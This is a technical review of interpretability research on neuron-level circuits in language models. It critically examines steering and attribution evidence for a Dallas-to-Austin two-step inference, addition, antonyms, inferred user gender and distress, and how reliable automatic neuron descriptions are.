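They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions, and wrote 50 questions of the same form about different cities. The model's reply always began with "Answer:", so that the next token would be the answer or its beginning. They attributed the sum of the five highest logits to neurons, without a counterfactual prompt, and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of that sum. They made an exception for twelve neurons that were active in every circuit, which they excluded by hand.

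For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. Each one's score is at least 0.5% of the sum they explain, so their scores add up to at least 128% of it. The total can exceed 100% because neurons on the same path get credit for the same effect.

In their follow-up paper, *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues report that the model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% as the answer to this question, and that the other leading candidates are "Texas", "The", "Oklahoma" and "Dallas". If these are the five tokens, a high score shows that a neuron is involved in producing one of them, but not that it helps the model choose the right one.

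From the 257 neurons, Arora and colleagues picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Layers | What some of them respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | No details given |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | "State" in English; in several languages; statehood |
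| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | "Capital" in English; in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Descriptions all mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Words ending in "un" |

The layers fit the two-step account reasonably well. Neurons for the city come early, those for giving a capital come later, and those for "Austin" are in the last two of the model's 32 layers. However, judging by the neurons' descriptions, the groups are less distinct than their names suggest. Neither neuron in the "Dallas" group is specific to Dallas, and one responds to places all over Texas. If that neuron is active for Dallas, it already carries much information about the state, so it is hard to say where the step from city to state begins.

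### What steering each group did

To check what the groups do, Arora and colleagues steered them. For a group $V$, they multiplied each neuron's activation by the same factor $\alpha$ and let the model continue:

$$M^{\mathrm{Steer}(V,\alpha)}(x) = M\big(x;\ \mathrm{do}(v = \alpha\,v(x))\ \text{for all } v\in V\big).$$

A factor of 1 leaves the neurons' activations unchanged, 0 sets them to zero, 2 doubles them, and a negative factor reverses their signs. For each group, the paper reports the result for one factor between −4 and 4.

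Steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and Arora and colleagues judged that each change fitted the group's supposed role. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model answered with the capital of a different state. The two-step account predicts this, since suppressing that group should remove the information about which state is meant but not the requirement to name a capital.

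Steering the "state" group didn't change the top answer. Perhaps the word "state" matters little here because "capital" and "Dallas" narrow the answer down enough. The failure also serves as an unplanned control. The group has six neurons, as many as any other, so steering a handful of high-scoring neurons evidently doesn't always change the answer.

Multiplying activations by −4 is a much stronger intervention than switching the neurons off. It changes each activation by five times its original value, while switching a neuron off changes its activation by the original value only. In *ADAG*, "Austin" has a probability of 96.5% and "Texas" about 1.6%, so "Austin" leads by about 4.1 logits. If effects grew in proportion to the change in activation, switching a group off would make "Texas" the top answer only if the group contributed the full 4.1 logits to this lead. With a factor of −4, a contribution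 of a little over 0.8 logits would be enough.

A negative factor can also introduce something new, because a gated neuron may activate positively on one thing and negatively on another. Neuron 12056 of layer 19, from the agreement circuit, has negative activations on English plural subjects and positive ones on Spanish and Portuguese verb forms for "to be able to". Reversing its sign on a plural subject would remove the information that the subject is plural and add a signal normally associated with those verb forms. Some of the 23 neurons in the Texas circuit could also respond to unrelated things with opposite signs, and the model's new answer might partly reflect these unrelated signals.

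Choosing the factor separately for each group adds to the problem. You are more likely to find a sensible change if you try a range of factors and report one that works than if you fix the factor beforehand. Arora and colleagues don't explain how they chose the factors for these six groups, so it's hard to know how much this affected the result.

### The same question with a fixed factor

Their follow-up paper removes both kinds of choice. Arora and colleagues had a program sort the neurons from all 50 questions into 64 groups, and then set each group to zero. They give complete results for three questions, whose correct answers are Austin, Sacramento and Atlanta. These are the most informative cases, with the labels that a language model gave the groups:

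| Correct answer | Group set to zero | Most likely answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | Capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| Austin | Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| Austin | Capital city initiation | Austin 87.9%, Texas 9.3% |
| Sacramento | Capital city first token | California 87.1%, CA 3.8% |
| Sacramento | Los Angeles California | Sacramento 89.1%, Los 7.3% |
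| Atlanta | Capital city first token | Georgia 96.5%, GA 0.8% |
| Atlanta | Georgia Savannah | Georgia 75.8%, Atlanta 5.5%, Columbia 4.9% |
| Atlanta | State name bias | Atlanta 43.6%, Georgia 34.0% |

Arora and colleagues write that the results for the Dallas question match those of the first paper, and the direction of the changes does match. With one group turned off, the model names the state instead of its capital, and with another turned off, it puts more weight on the capitals of other states. ("Oklahoma" is presumably the first token of "Oklahoma City".) But only one of the 25 groups for this question changed the top answer when set to zero, compared with five of the six hand-picked groups. The groups differ as well as the factor, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the choice of factor. Still, the difference shows that the earlier result depends on how the researchers chose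 their groups and factors.

Some of these effects are larger than the top answer alone suggests. Turning off just the "Dallas Texas" group cut the lead of "Austin", the right state's capital, over "Oklahoma" from about 5.1 logits to 0.9. Although "Austin" remained the top answer, I think this is better evidence for a "Texas" step than the original steering result, partly because nobody tuned the intervention.

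Switching off the "Los Angeles California" group left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, only a few points below where most other interventions left it. The model may have other neurons that supply the state, or it may get from the city to "Sacramento" without needing the state. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

On the Atlanta question, most interventions left "Georgia" at around 60 to 70% and "Atlanta" at around 30%, so the model apparently gives the wrong answer to begin with, stopping at the state instead of going on to the capital. Switching off the "state name bias" group made "Atlanta" the top answer, which suggests that the model had the capital available but some neurons pushed too strongly toward the state's name. Correctly predicting this repair would have been good evidence for a circuit, but the researchers set every group to zero in turn and did not single this one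 out in advance.

### A single neuron for "say a capital"

The first paper also has a steering experiment with much less room for choice. It concerns neuron 8079 of layer 23, the highest-scoring member of the "say a capital" group. Arora and colleagues write it as L23/N8079−, where the minus sign means that its negative activations matter. Its automatic description is the word "is" in connection with state capitals.

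Arora and colleagues steered this neuron on all 50 questions, with factors from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. For each factor, they recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. Steering could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most questions, though they don't give the exact number in the text.

None of these factors reverses the neuron's sign or more than doubles its normal activation, and the researchers used the same factors on every question. One neuron out of 458,752 can therefore determine whether the model answers "Austin" or "Texas", and similarly for most other states. This is surprising because people had expected each concept in the model to involve hundreds of neurons.

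The neuron seems to help the model give a capital rather than a state. It has the same effect across many states, so it doesn't seem to store any particular capital. Arora and colleagues take the neuron as evidence that the model maps states to their capitals in its hidden activations.

But answering "Texas" doesn't show that the model had been using Texas to find Austin. "Texas" is already the second most likely answer without steering, so anything that specifically weakens "Austin" will tend to make "Texas" the most likely. A model could have learned two separate associations, from Dallas to Texas and from Dallas directly to Austin. Switching off its "say a capital" neuron would also change the answer from "Austin" to "Texas", even though the model hadn't made a two-step inference.

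The effect of suppressing the "Texas" group is harder to explain in this way. If "Austin" came only from a direct association with Dallas, removing Texas shouldn't lead the model to name other states' capitals. Together, the two interventions suggest that the model combines two pieces of information, that the answer should be a capital and that it should belong to Texas. They don't establish whether the model gets the second piece from neurons for Dallas, which depends on the edge between the two groups. Arora and colleagues report how steering changed the model's answers, but not how it changed the activations of neurons in other groups.

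### The same inference in learned features

The question comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They traced the circuit in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, using the method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), and sorted the features into groups by hand.

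In their graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". They also found a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" alongside this route, so this model used both a two-step inference and a direct association. With neurons, a direct edge from the "Dallas" group to the "say Austin" group would indicate such a shortcut, as in the three-neuron example.

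Lindsey and colleagues also measured how suppressing some features affected others within the graph, which the neuron study did not do. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the "Texas" and "Austin" features less active but hardly changed the "say a capital" features. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. The two inputs therefore affect different parts of the circuit before their effects combine.

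Some of this agreement is automatic, as the researchers point out. To intervene on cross-layer features, they apply the change up to a chosen layer and hold activations before that layer at fixed values. Effects on features before that layer therefore have to agree with the direct effects in the graph, whether or not the original model works that way. Only effects on later features and on the model's answer can contradict the graph. Lindsey and colleagues consider the effects on the answer the most important evidence.

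In their best test of the two-step account, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". This answer would be unlikely if the intervention had merely disrupted the model, or if the model went from Dallas to Austin only by a direct association. The result shows that the information about the state determines which capital the model names.

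The researchers were also free to choose how strongly to intervene. They suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original activation, and some swaps needed a larger boost than others to change the answer, particularly when the new features didn't represent a US state. But a large boost alone doesn't explain why the answer would be the capital of the state they inserted. The choice of factor matters less when an experiment predicts one specific new answer than when many changes would count as a success.

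Neuronpedia, a website where people can build and steer such graphs, uses the Dallas prompt as its worked example. Suppressing the group of features for "capital" there also gives "Texas", so the change from capital to state occurs with learned features as well as with neurons. The same objection applies, since "Texas" may already have been the second most likely answer.

### How much hand selection weakens the evidence

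Arora and colleagues' six groups match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model with different units. Arora and colleagues call this striking, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because they knew the categories beforehand and picked neurons with meaningful descriptions from a set of 257. For example, a neuron that responds mainly to Houston doesn't obviously belong in a "Dallas" group unless one is already looking for that group.

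The grouping also doesn't seem to be fixed. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues test their automatic descriptions on eight hand-made groups for the same circuit, including "location" and "say a location". Both sets may be reasonable summaries, but a different number of groups would have given a different diagram.

We know little about the 234 neurons that Arora and colleagues left out of their selection. Some may also represent Texas but have unhelpful descriptions. Others may belong to a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Arora and colleagues also didn't measure how much of the model's answer the 23 selected neurons could reproduce on their own, though they had done so for agreement. The 23 neurons are therefore examples of what the circuit contains, and we don't know whether they are enough to account for the answer.

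The steering results still mean something even though the groups were selected by hand, because a flattering description of a neuron doesn't change the effect of altering its activation. But the results lack a comparison with groups chosen in some other way. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a post about finding important neurons with gradients, includes a simple version of this comparison. Steering the 100 top-ranked neurons, out of 239,616 in the model, shifted the logits by 11.06 and changed the model's prediction, while steering random neurons shifted them by 0.05.

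This rules out the idea that steering any 100 neurons would work. But most neurons in a model have almost no effect on a given answer, so random neurons are a weak control. A better control for the Texas circuit would steer groups of the same size from the other 234 neurons, which also have high scores, over the same range of factors. If those groups changed the answer just as often and in equally sensible ways, the descriptions would have contributed little. If they mostly left the answer as "Austin" or produced nonsense, the case for the six groups would be much stronger.

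Lindsey and colleagues also grouped their features by hand, and they describe their diagrams as subjective simplifications. But they chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they couldn't adjust a group after seeing it fail. Arora and colleagues don't mention a similar precaution. Lindsey and colleagues also chose which prompts to present. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are among the successes. Arora and colleagues chose the same question, so they started from a case that was already known to work in another model. They ran the analysis on 50 questions, which helps somewhat, but all 50 have the same form.

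A researcher could repeat the swap experiment on neurons without training anything. In the Dallas question, they would suppress the "Texas" neurons and set the "California" neurons to the activations they have in a question about a Californian city. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes a related attempt, which used prompts that favoured Austin or Sacramento and transferred activation differences from one prompt to the other to see whether the fact would move with them. After several ways of choosing neurons had failed, a ranking by activation difference times gradient pointed to neuron 270 of layer 19 at the last token.

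But a neuron at the last token may only help to select the answer. Following the inference from its beginning would also require intervening where the model processes the city's name. In Llama, a first step could be to suppress the two "Dallas" neurons and measure the two "Texas" neurons, which takes one more run of the model per question.

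## What do neuron circuits contain for addition, antonyms, user traits and distress?

Arora and colleagues found the neurons for "Texas" and "Austin" by reading neuron descriptions and picking the ones that looked meaningful. In an appendix, they used labelled examples to search more systematically on three other tasks: adding two numbers, naming the opposite of a word in nine languages, and guessing a user's gender. Shabalin and Piotrowski used neuron attribution to study signs of distress in a different model. Researchers tested some of these neurons by changing their activations and measuring the effect on the model's answers, but for the rest we know only that their scores correlate with a label.

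### Searching a circuit with labels

The search starts from a property that each example either has or lacks, such as whether a sum ends in 7. Let $\mathcal{D}^+$ be the examples with the property and $\mathcal{D}^-$ those without it. For each neuron $v$, Arora and colleagues compute the attribution score on every example and then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(v) = P_{x^+\sim\mathcal{D}^+,\;x^-\sim\mathcal{D}^-}\big[\mathrm{Attr}_v(x^+) > \mathrm{Attr}_v(x^-)\big].$$

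A neuron's AUROC is the probability that it scores higher on a random example with the property than on a random example without it. (AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and that area equals this probability.) Suppose a neuron scores 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 on three sums ending in 7, and 0.2 and 0.0 on two other sums. The sum ending in 7 has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A neuron whose scores are unrelated to the property has an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC of 0 separates the examples as well as an AUROC of 1, but the examples with the property have the lower scores.

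Ties are common because a neuron may pass the circuit's threshold on only some examples, and it apparently counts as zero on the rest. The published values fit the usual convention of counting a tie as half a win. Under that convention, a neuron that is in the circuit for 90% of the sums ending in 7, and for no other sums, gets 0.9 + 0.1/2 = 0.95.

Because the search uses attribution scores and not activations, it skips neurons that respond to a 7 but don't affect the answer. However, AUROC depends on the order of the scores, not their size. Neuron 9428 of layer 31 has an AUROC of 0.94 for sums ending in 5, although its average score on those sums is zero. The AUROC is still high because the neuron works slightly against the output on other sums.

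### Last digits and tens digits

For addition, Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit, they found at least one neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The table lists the best neurons, with a plus or minus for the sign of the activation that matters. The two right-hand columns give the average score, apparently as a share of the output that the scores explain.

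| Sum ends in | Layer | Neuron | AUROC | Score on these sums | Score on other sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 9319+ | 0.955 | 1.13% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 21 | 10677− | 0.999 | 2.40% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 28 | 11237− | 0.998 | 3.67% | 0.00% |
| 3 | 28 | 3626− | 0.952 | 1.24% | 0.00% |
| 4 | 21 | 9891+ | 0.939 | 0.80% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 28 | 10278− | 0.995 | 1.93% | 0.00% |
| 6 | 21 | 7106+ | 0.981 | 1.58% | 0.01% |
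| 7 | 23 | 9990− | 0.997 | 1.64% | 0.00% |
| 8 | 28 | 9154− | 0.945 | 1.20% | 0.00% |
| 9 | 22 | 6220− | 0.977 | 1.00% | 0.00% |

On a grid with one number along each axis, the high scores form diagonal stripes, because all pairs with the same sum lie on one diagonal and the sums on every tenth diagonal end in the same digit. Ameisen and colleagues had found the same pattern in the features of a cross-layer transcoder. The neurons' automatic descriptions mostly omit this role and mention dates, lists or numbers in general.

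A search through many neurons can find good separations by luck. To check for this, Arora and colleagues repeated the search for the remainders after division by each number from 2 to 9. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, the AUROCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. For 4, 6 and 8, they were higher but generally below 0.8. Only two neurons stood out: one that distinguishes odd from even sums, and one in the last layer that lowers the output when the sum is not a multiple of 5.

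A neuron for a last digit will also partly separate sums by remainder when the divisor shares a factor with 10. For example, a neuron that scores highly on exactly the sums ending in 1 gets an AUROC of 0.75 for remainder 1 after division by 5, because half of the sums with that remainder end in 1 and the other half end in 6. For division by 3, it gets about 0.5. The results of the check are therefore roughly what we would expect from last-digit neurons, and the table above is unlikely to be due to luck.

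The neurons for the tens digit are less clean. For four of the ten digits (1, 2, 5 and 7), no neuron on the published list reaches 0.9 or 0.1, and the patterns on the grid are noisier. Arora and colleagues suggest that these neurons may instead track the approximate size of the sum.

Some neurons look periodic instead. Neuron 11837 of layer 20 has an AUROC of 0.93 for both 3 and 4 as the tens digit. A neuron that is in the circuit only for sums from 30 to 49 and from 130 to 149 would get 0.94 for both digits. A neuron that is in the circuit only for sums from 30 to 49 would score much lower, because most sums with a tens digit of 3 are in the 130s. Neuron 5338 of layer 19 separates sums with a tens digit of 2 or 7 from other sums, and the values of those two digits are 50 apart.

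All of this evidence comes from attribution and correlation. The scores estimate the neurons' effect on the answer, and the labels show on which sums they have that effect. Arora and colleagues mention steering as one way to examine the neurons they find, but report no steering results for addition, antonyms or user traits.

### What happens when researchers remove arithmetic neurons

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* had already reported the same kinds of neurons, and it does include interventions. It covers four models, focusing on Llama 3 8B. The researchers used prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and measured each neuron's effect by activation patching, so their ranking doesn't depend on gradients. The circuit stayed highly faithful with the top 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and late layers. That makes 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations, many more than for verb agreement, though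 the two studies used different metrics and chose their neurons differently.

The researchers call these neurons heuristics because each one follows a simple rule about the numbers. Neuron 12439 of layer 24, for example, is strongly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. No single rule gives the answer, but if another neuron raises the logits of all numbers ending in 8, then both neurons raise only 158, 168 and 178, and a third rule can narrow these down further. Other neurons respond to just one of the two numbers in the problem, for instance when it is even, and often prepare information for later layers.

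A program assigned 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one kind of rule by comparing the prompts that most activated each neuron with the prompts to which the rule applied. This shows only correlation, so the researchers then set all neurons assigned to one kind of rule to zero and tested prompts that the model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell by an average of 29% from 95% on prompts to which the rule applied, and generally fell less on other prompts. In a second experiment, they used the numbers in each prompt to predict which rules should matter and removed neurons for those rules. This harmed performance far more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply.

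The second experiment is especially convincing because the rules predict which prompts the model will do worse on. The rules explain the model's mistakes less well. Prompts it answered wrongly had more matching neurons on average than prompts it answered correctly, so the mistakes don't seem to come from too few rules applying. However, those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support when the model was wrong.

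### Addition as a set of waves

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found something closer to a general method for adding numbers than to a bag of separate rules in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. When asked questions like "what month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, rather than moving six places around a circle of months. Later layers then turn 14 into February.

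To show this, they trained a procedure to find small subspaces of the residual stream that carry the sum, then copied a subspace's contents from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60% of cases the model gave the expected sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. The subspace often held the correct sum even when the model had got the month wrong, as with "twenty months after October". For such questions, copying the subspace produced the right sum in 63% of interventions.

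The two numbers come together in the MLP layer of layer 18, at the last token. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 of that layer's 14,336 neurons, which the model also uses for weekdays and hours. They did not choose these neurons by gradient attribution. Each neuron has a direction $d$ in which it moves the residual stream, and the test is how much of this direction lies within the subspace for the sum:

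$$\omega(d) = \frac{\lVert R^{\top}d\rVert}{\lVert d\rVert},$$

where the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. A value of 1 means that the neuron writes only into the subspace. The 28 neurons are those above 0.4.

Groups of these neurons represent the sum $s$ with waves, $\cos(2\pi s/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi s/T)$, with periods $T$ such as 2, 5 and 10. A wave with period 2 distinguishes even from odd, and a wave with period 10 depends only on the last digit. A single wave separates one last digit from the others only weakly, but a combination can single it out. For example, adding cosines with periods 2, 5 and 10 that all peak when the last digit is 0 gives 3.0 for that digit and at most 0.5 for any other.

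The two descriptions of addition may fit together if later neurons combine the waves into sharp responses to one digit. The waves are in layer 18, while the best last-digit neurons in Arora and colleagues' search are in layers 21 to 28. Someone who examined only those later neurons would see what look like separate rules. The apparently periodic tens-digit neurons would fit this explanation too, because 50 and 100 are among the periods that Feucht and colleagues found for addition. Nobody has traced the connections between the two sets of neurons in these studies, but the edge scores for neuron circuits would be a natural way to try.

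Attribution scores can fail to show a wave, which may be one reason the search for other remainders found so few neurons for 2 and 5, even if neurons in layer 18 carry waves. Suppose a neuron's activation is +1 for even sums and −1 for odd ones, and it supports the right answer equally in both cases. The gradient then changes sign along with the activation, so the score is the same for every sum and the AUROC is 0.5. If the search used activations instead, the neuron would separate even from odd sums perfectly.

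Feucht and colleagues also changed the waves directly. They learned where the waves were from addition prompts alone, then set them to a different sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. This moved the answers towards those matching the new sum. But they had to make the waves ten times as strong as normal, which they think suggests that the waves alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

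Setting all 28 neurons to zero cuts addition accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%, which is the clearest evidence for their role. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite this figure in their own study of the mechanism. They looked for it in transcoders trained on layer 18, selecting features by the same overlap test. In a transcoder with 131,072 features, 87 passed. Subtracting their contributions from the MLP output reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as much as removing the neurons did.

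Most of the 87 are neuron features, meaning that they closely copy single neurons. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's appendix, removing only the 63 features with output directions close to a neuron's left accuracy at 75.2%, and removing the other 24 as well brought it down to 30.6%. In their main text, however, they attribute the fall to 30.6% to the neuron features.

Those 24 had no noticeable effect when removed alone, so Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of incomplete training. But removing them along with the other 63 caused a further drop of 45 percentage points, which could not happen if they did nothing. Each group may partly compensate for the loss of the other, or losing the 63 may leave the right answer with such a small lead that any further loss changes it. Either way, the experiment confirms that the 87 features together capture most of what the 28 neurons do, but not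 that the close copies alone do.

### Antonyms in nine languages

For antonyms, Arora and colleagues used 54 prompts that asked the model for the opposite of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Hindi and Arabic. They traced a circuit for each prompt and searched for neurons that matched the language, the word (the "concept") or the kind of contrast (the "attribute"), such as temperature. Lindsey and colleagues had studied the same task with learned features.

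Hundreds of neurons separated the languages well, and tens separated words or attributes. The language neurons occur throughout the model, but most are in the last layers. One neuron in the last layer accounts for about 24% of the explained output on Hindi prompts and none on the other prompts. Despite such high scores, the researchers found no single neuron that controls the output language by itself.

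The word neurons are more interesting because each word appears only once per language. Neuron 1694 of layer 16, whose automatic description includes "hot" and its variants, has an AUROC of 1.000 for that word, so it scores higher on each of the nine prompts about "hot" than on any of the other 45. Its role therefore can't depend on one language's spelling or on one alphabet. Neuron 13885 of layer 14 similarly separates "hot" and "cold" from the size and speed words in all nine languages.

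But the labels can't distinguish neurons that represent the word in the question from neurons that help produce the answer. The six words form three pairs of opposites, so the correct answer to a question about "cold" is always "hot". For example, neuron 5654 of layer 26 has an AUROC of 0.988 for questions about "cold", but its description refers to high temperatures, so it probably promotes "hot".

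This could affect many of the strongest neurons on the list. Arora and colleagues write that word neurons are in the early and middle layers, but for each of the six words, the neuron with the largest positive score is between layers 22 and 27, rather late in the model. Prompts asking for a translation or a synonym of "cold" would help separate the two roles, because the answer would no longer be "hot".

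No neuron stood out for the antonym relation itself. Arora and colleagues contrast this with the state capitals, where one important neuron was active on every prompt. The AUROC search could not have found an antonym neuron, because every prompt asks for an antonym, leaving no second group to compare with. A candidate would need a high score on all 54 prompts, and it would be hard to distinguish from neurons that are always active. The relation might also be spread over several neurons, or depend on attention heads, which these circuits don't include as nodes.

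Chance is a bigger concern here than it was for addition because the dataset is small, with only six prompts per language. A neuron with random scores has roughly a one in 2,000 chance of reaching an AUROC of 0.9 or 0.1 for a given language. Across nine languages, about four in every thousand such neurons would reach either threshold for at least one language. The chance of an AUROC of exactly 1 for a given language is only about one in 26 million, so the many language neurons that reach it did not do so by chance. Still, the evidence for every neuron in this task is attribution and correlation with a label, and no intervention confirms it.

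### What the model infers about a user

The third task concerns what the model infers about the user. In each example that Arora and colleagues wrote, a user mentions something about themselves and asks for the information box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about them. The researchers write the model's reply up to the value of the "gender" field, so the next token is the model's guess. For instance, when one user says that they lift heavy weights at the gym, the model answers "Male".

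The same format could elicit guesses about nationality, occupation or religion, but the published results are for gender. The researchers list neurons with an AUROC above 0.8 or below 0.2 and an average score of at least 2.5%. Several have descriptions related to gender. Neuron 4684 of layer 24, described as responding to gender markers, has an AUROC of 1.000 for male users. Neuron 7765 of layer 18, described as responding to gender identity and pronouns, has an AUROC of 0.999 for non-binary users, with an average score of 10.0% for them and 1.8% for others. The results for female users are weaker, with only two neurons on the list and a best AUROC of 0.902.

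The list also gives a reason to be cautious about the method. Seven of the neurons listed for non-binary users are among the twelve always-active ones that Arora and colleagues excluded from the Dallas circuit. The researchers say they used exactly the same method here, but they evidently did not exclude these seven. The seven neurons have AUROCs between 0.005 and 0.14, which would make them excellent gender detectors by the standard of the search.

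All seven neurons have high scores for every user, and the scores are somewhat lower for non-binary users. For neuron 4255 of layer 9, the average is 9.7% for non-binary users and 13.5% for the others. The cause could be as simple as a difference in prompt wording or logit size. The same could be true of neurons with more fitting descriptions, and a high AUROC alone can't rule this out. The paper also doesn't give the number of examples, so it is hard to judge how easily such values could arise by chance.

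Even a neuron that tracks gender may not be part of a lasting representation of the user. The researchers make the model state a gender, so it may infer the gender only at that moment, and some of the neurons may just promote the word "Male". Arora and colleagues call the dataset relatively contrived. They also note that the model doesn't store its inferences at a fixed token position, which makes them hard to read out. A stronger test would be to suppress the candidate neurons in a conversation where nobody asks about gender, such as a request for gift ideas, and see whether the suggestions change.

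### Distress under repeated rejection

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied distress in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. They define distress as strong negative emotion in the model's writing, whether or not the model feels anything. To induce it, they adapted a procedure by Soligo and colleagues. The model gets an unsolvable puzzle, and after each of its first two attempts, the user says that the answer is wrong and that a correct one exists. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the frustration in the model's replies from 0 to 10 across 80 such conversations. It rated 10% of the first replies and 62.5% of the final ones 5 or higher.

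From these conversations they computed a steering vector, a direction added to the residual stream to bring about some behaviour. They averaged the layer 30 activations over the 82 replies rated at least 5 and subtracted the average over the 80 first replies. Adding this vector while the model reads a short question puts it into a similar state without the long conversation, so one forward pass is enough for attribution.

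In the other cases, attribution runs from the model's output back to the neurons. Here the researchers also treated the vector as an input to the graph, to find the neurons through which it acts. They chose as targets four positions in the reply where the steered model favored a word to which the unsteered model gave a very low probability. They then collected the neurons in layers 30 to 45 with a direct edge from the vector, about 100 for each position.

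Claude Haiku then filtered the candidates and kept 41 neurons. For each candidate, it received the text on which the neuron was most active and the tokens the neuron most promotes or suppresses, and judged whether emotional disturbance would change the neuron's behaviour. The paper's examples include neurons that promote "sorry" and "apologize", and one that promotes "guilt" and "mistake". Because the filter selected neurons that appeared related to emotional disturbance, their descriptions are not independent evidence that the graph had found the right ones.

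Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether these neurons matter by multiplying each one's column in the down projection by −4, which has the same effect on the rest of the model as multiplying the neuron's activation by −4 on every token. The average distress rating fell from 5.1 to 3.9, and the share of conversations rated 5 or higher fell from 66% to 31%. Scores on the standard tests MMLU (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (truthfulness) stayed the same to three decimal places.

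The edit is permanent and applies to all text, so its lack of effect on the two tests is useful evidence that it does no general damage. But the tests don't involve repeated rejection or emotional language, and they can't show whether the edit also changes, say, how the model apologises for a real mistake. The raters' scores might also have fallen because the model uses fewer words like "sorry", even if whatever leads it to write them has changed little. Shabalin and Piotrowski also report no comparison with candidates that Haiku rejected, so, as with the hand-picked Texas neurons, others from the same graph might have worked just as well.

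The vector may mix distress with other things, such as the effect of being told that an answer is wrong. Most of the highly rated replies probably came after the user had rejected an answer, and none of the first replies did, so the difference between the two averages probably reflects this too. The graph begins at the vector in layer 30, so it covers only how the model expresses this state, not how the puzzle and the user's replies produce it. Tracing that would require running attribution on the full three-turn conversations.

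## Can anyone read what the neurons in a circuit mean?

Arora and colleagues picked the Texas neurons by their descriptions, and Shabalin and Piotrowski had a language model pick the distress neurons by the text and tokens associated with them. Both methods assume that it is possible to tell what a neuron does. Faithfulness and completeness don't measure this, so a circuit of 200 neurons would get the same scores even if nobody could interpret any of them. Evidence that neuron circuits are small therefore doesn't show that their neurons can be interpreted, and the evidence for interpretability is weaker.

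### Descriptions based on activations

Llama 3.1 8B has far too many neurons for people to describe by hand. The usual way to automate this comes from OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. One language model, the explainer, generates a description of a neuron from passages in which the neuron was strongly active. Another, the simulator, uses the description to predict how active the neuron is on each token of a passage. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. OpenAI found that the vast majority of its descriptions scored poorly, and that even GPT-4's were worse than those written by people.

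Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to write the descriptions cheaply, generated 20 for each neuron, and kept the one with the best simulator score. By automated measures, these descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. The descriptions of the Texas neurons come from this collection.

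A high score doesn't guarantee a precise description. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the description mentions only "stop", the simulator may predict activity on every "stop", and the correlation can still be high. Generating more candidate descriptions doesn't solve this, because the choice among them depends on scores from the same simulator.

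Polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings, are also hard to describe, because a single description must either leave out some meanings or be vague enough to cover them all. *NeuronScope* (2026) therefore breaks candidate explanations into simple parts, groups the parts by meaning, and uses the neuron's activations to revise the descriptions.

Even a precise description may miss what a neuron does in a circuit, because it covers only when the neuron is active, not how the neuron affects the output. Some of the neurons that Arora and colleagues found for the last digit of a sum have descriptions about dates or conjunctions. These may be correct about when the neurons are active in ordinary text, which contains many more dates than addition problems. The description of one agreement neuron is the token "podem", Portuguese for "they can". The token is a plural verb form, but someone searching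 the descriptions for grammatical number wouldn't find this neuron.

The researchers could identify these neurons' roles because they had labelled sums and sentence pairs. If they had chosen the addition neurons by their descriptions, as they did for the Texas circuit, they would probably have discarded some of the best ones.

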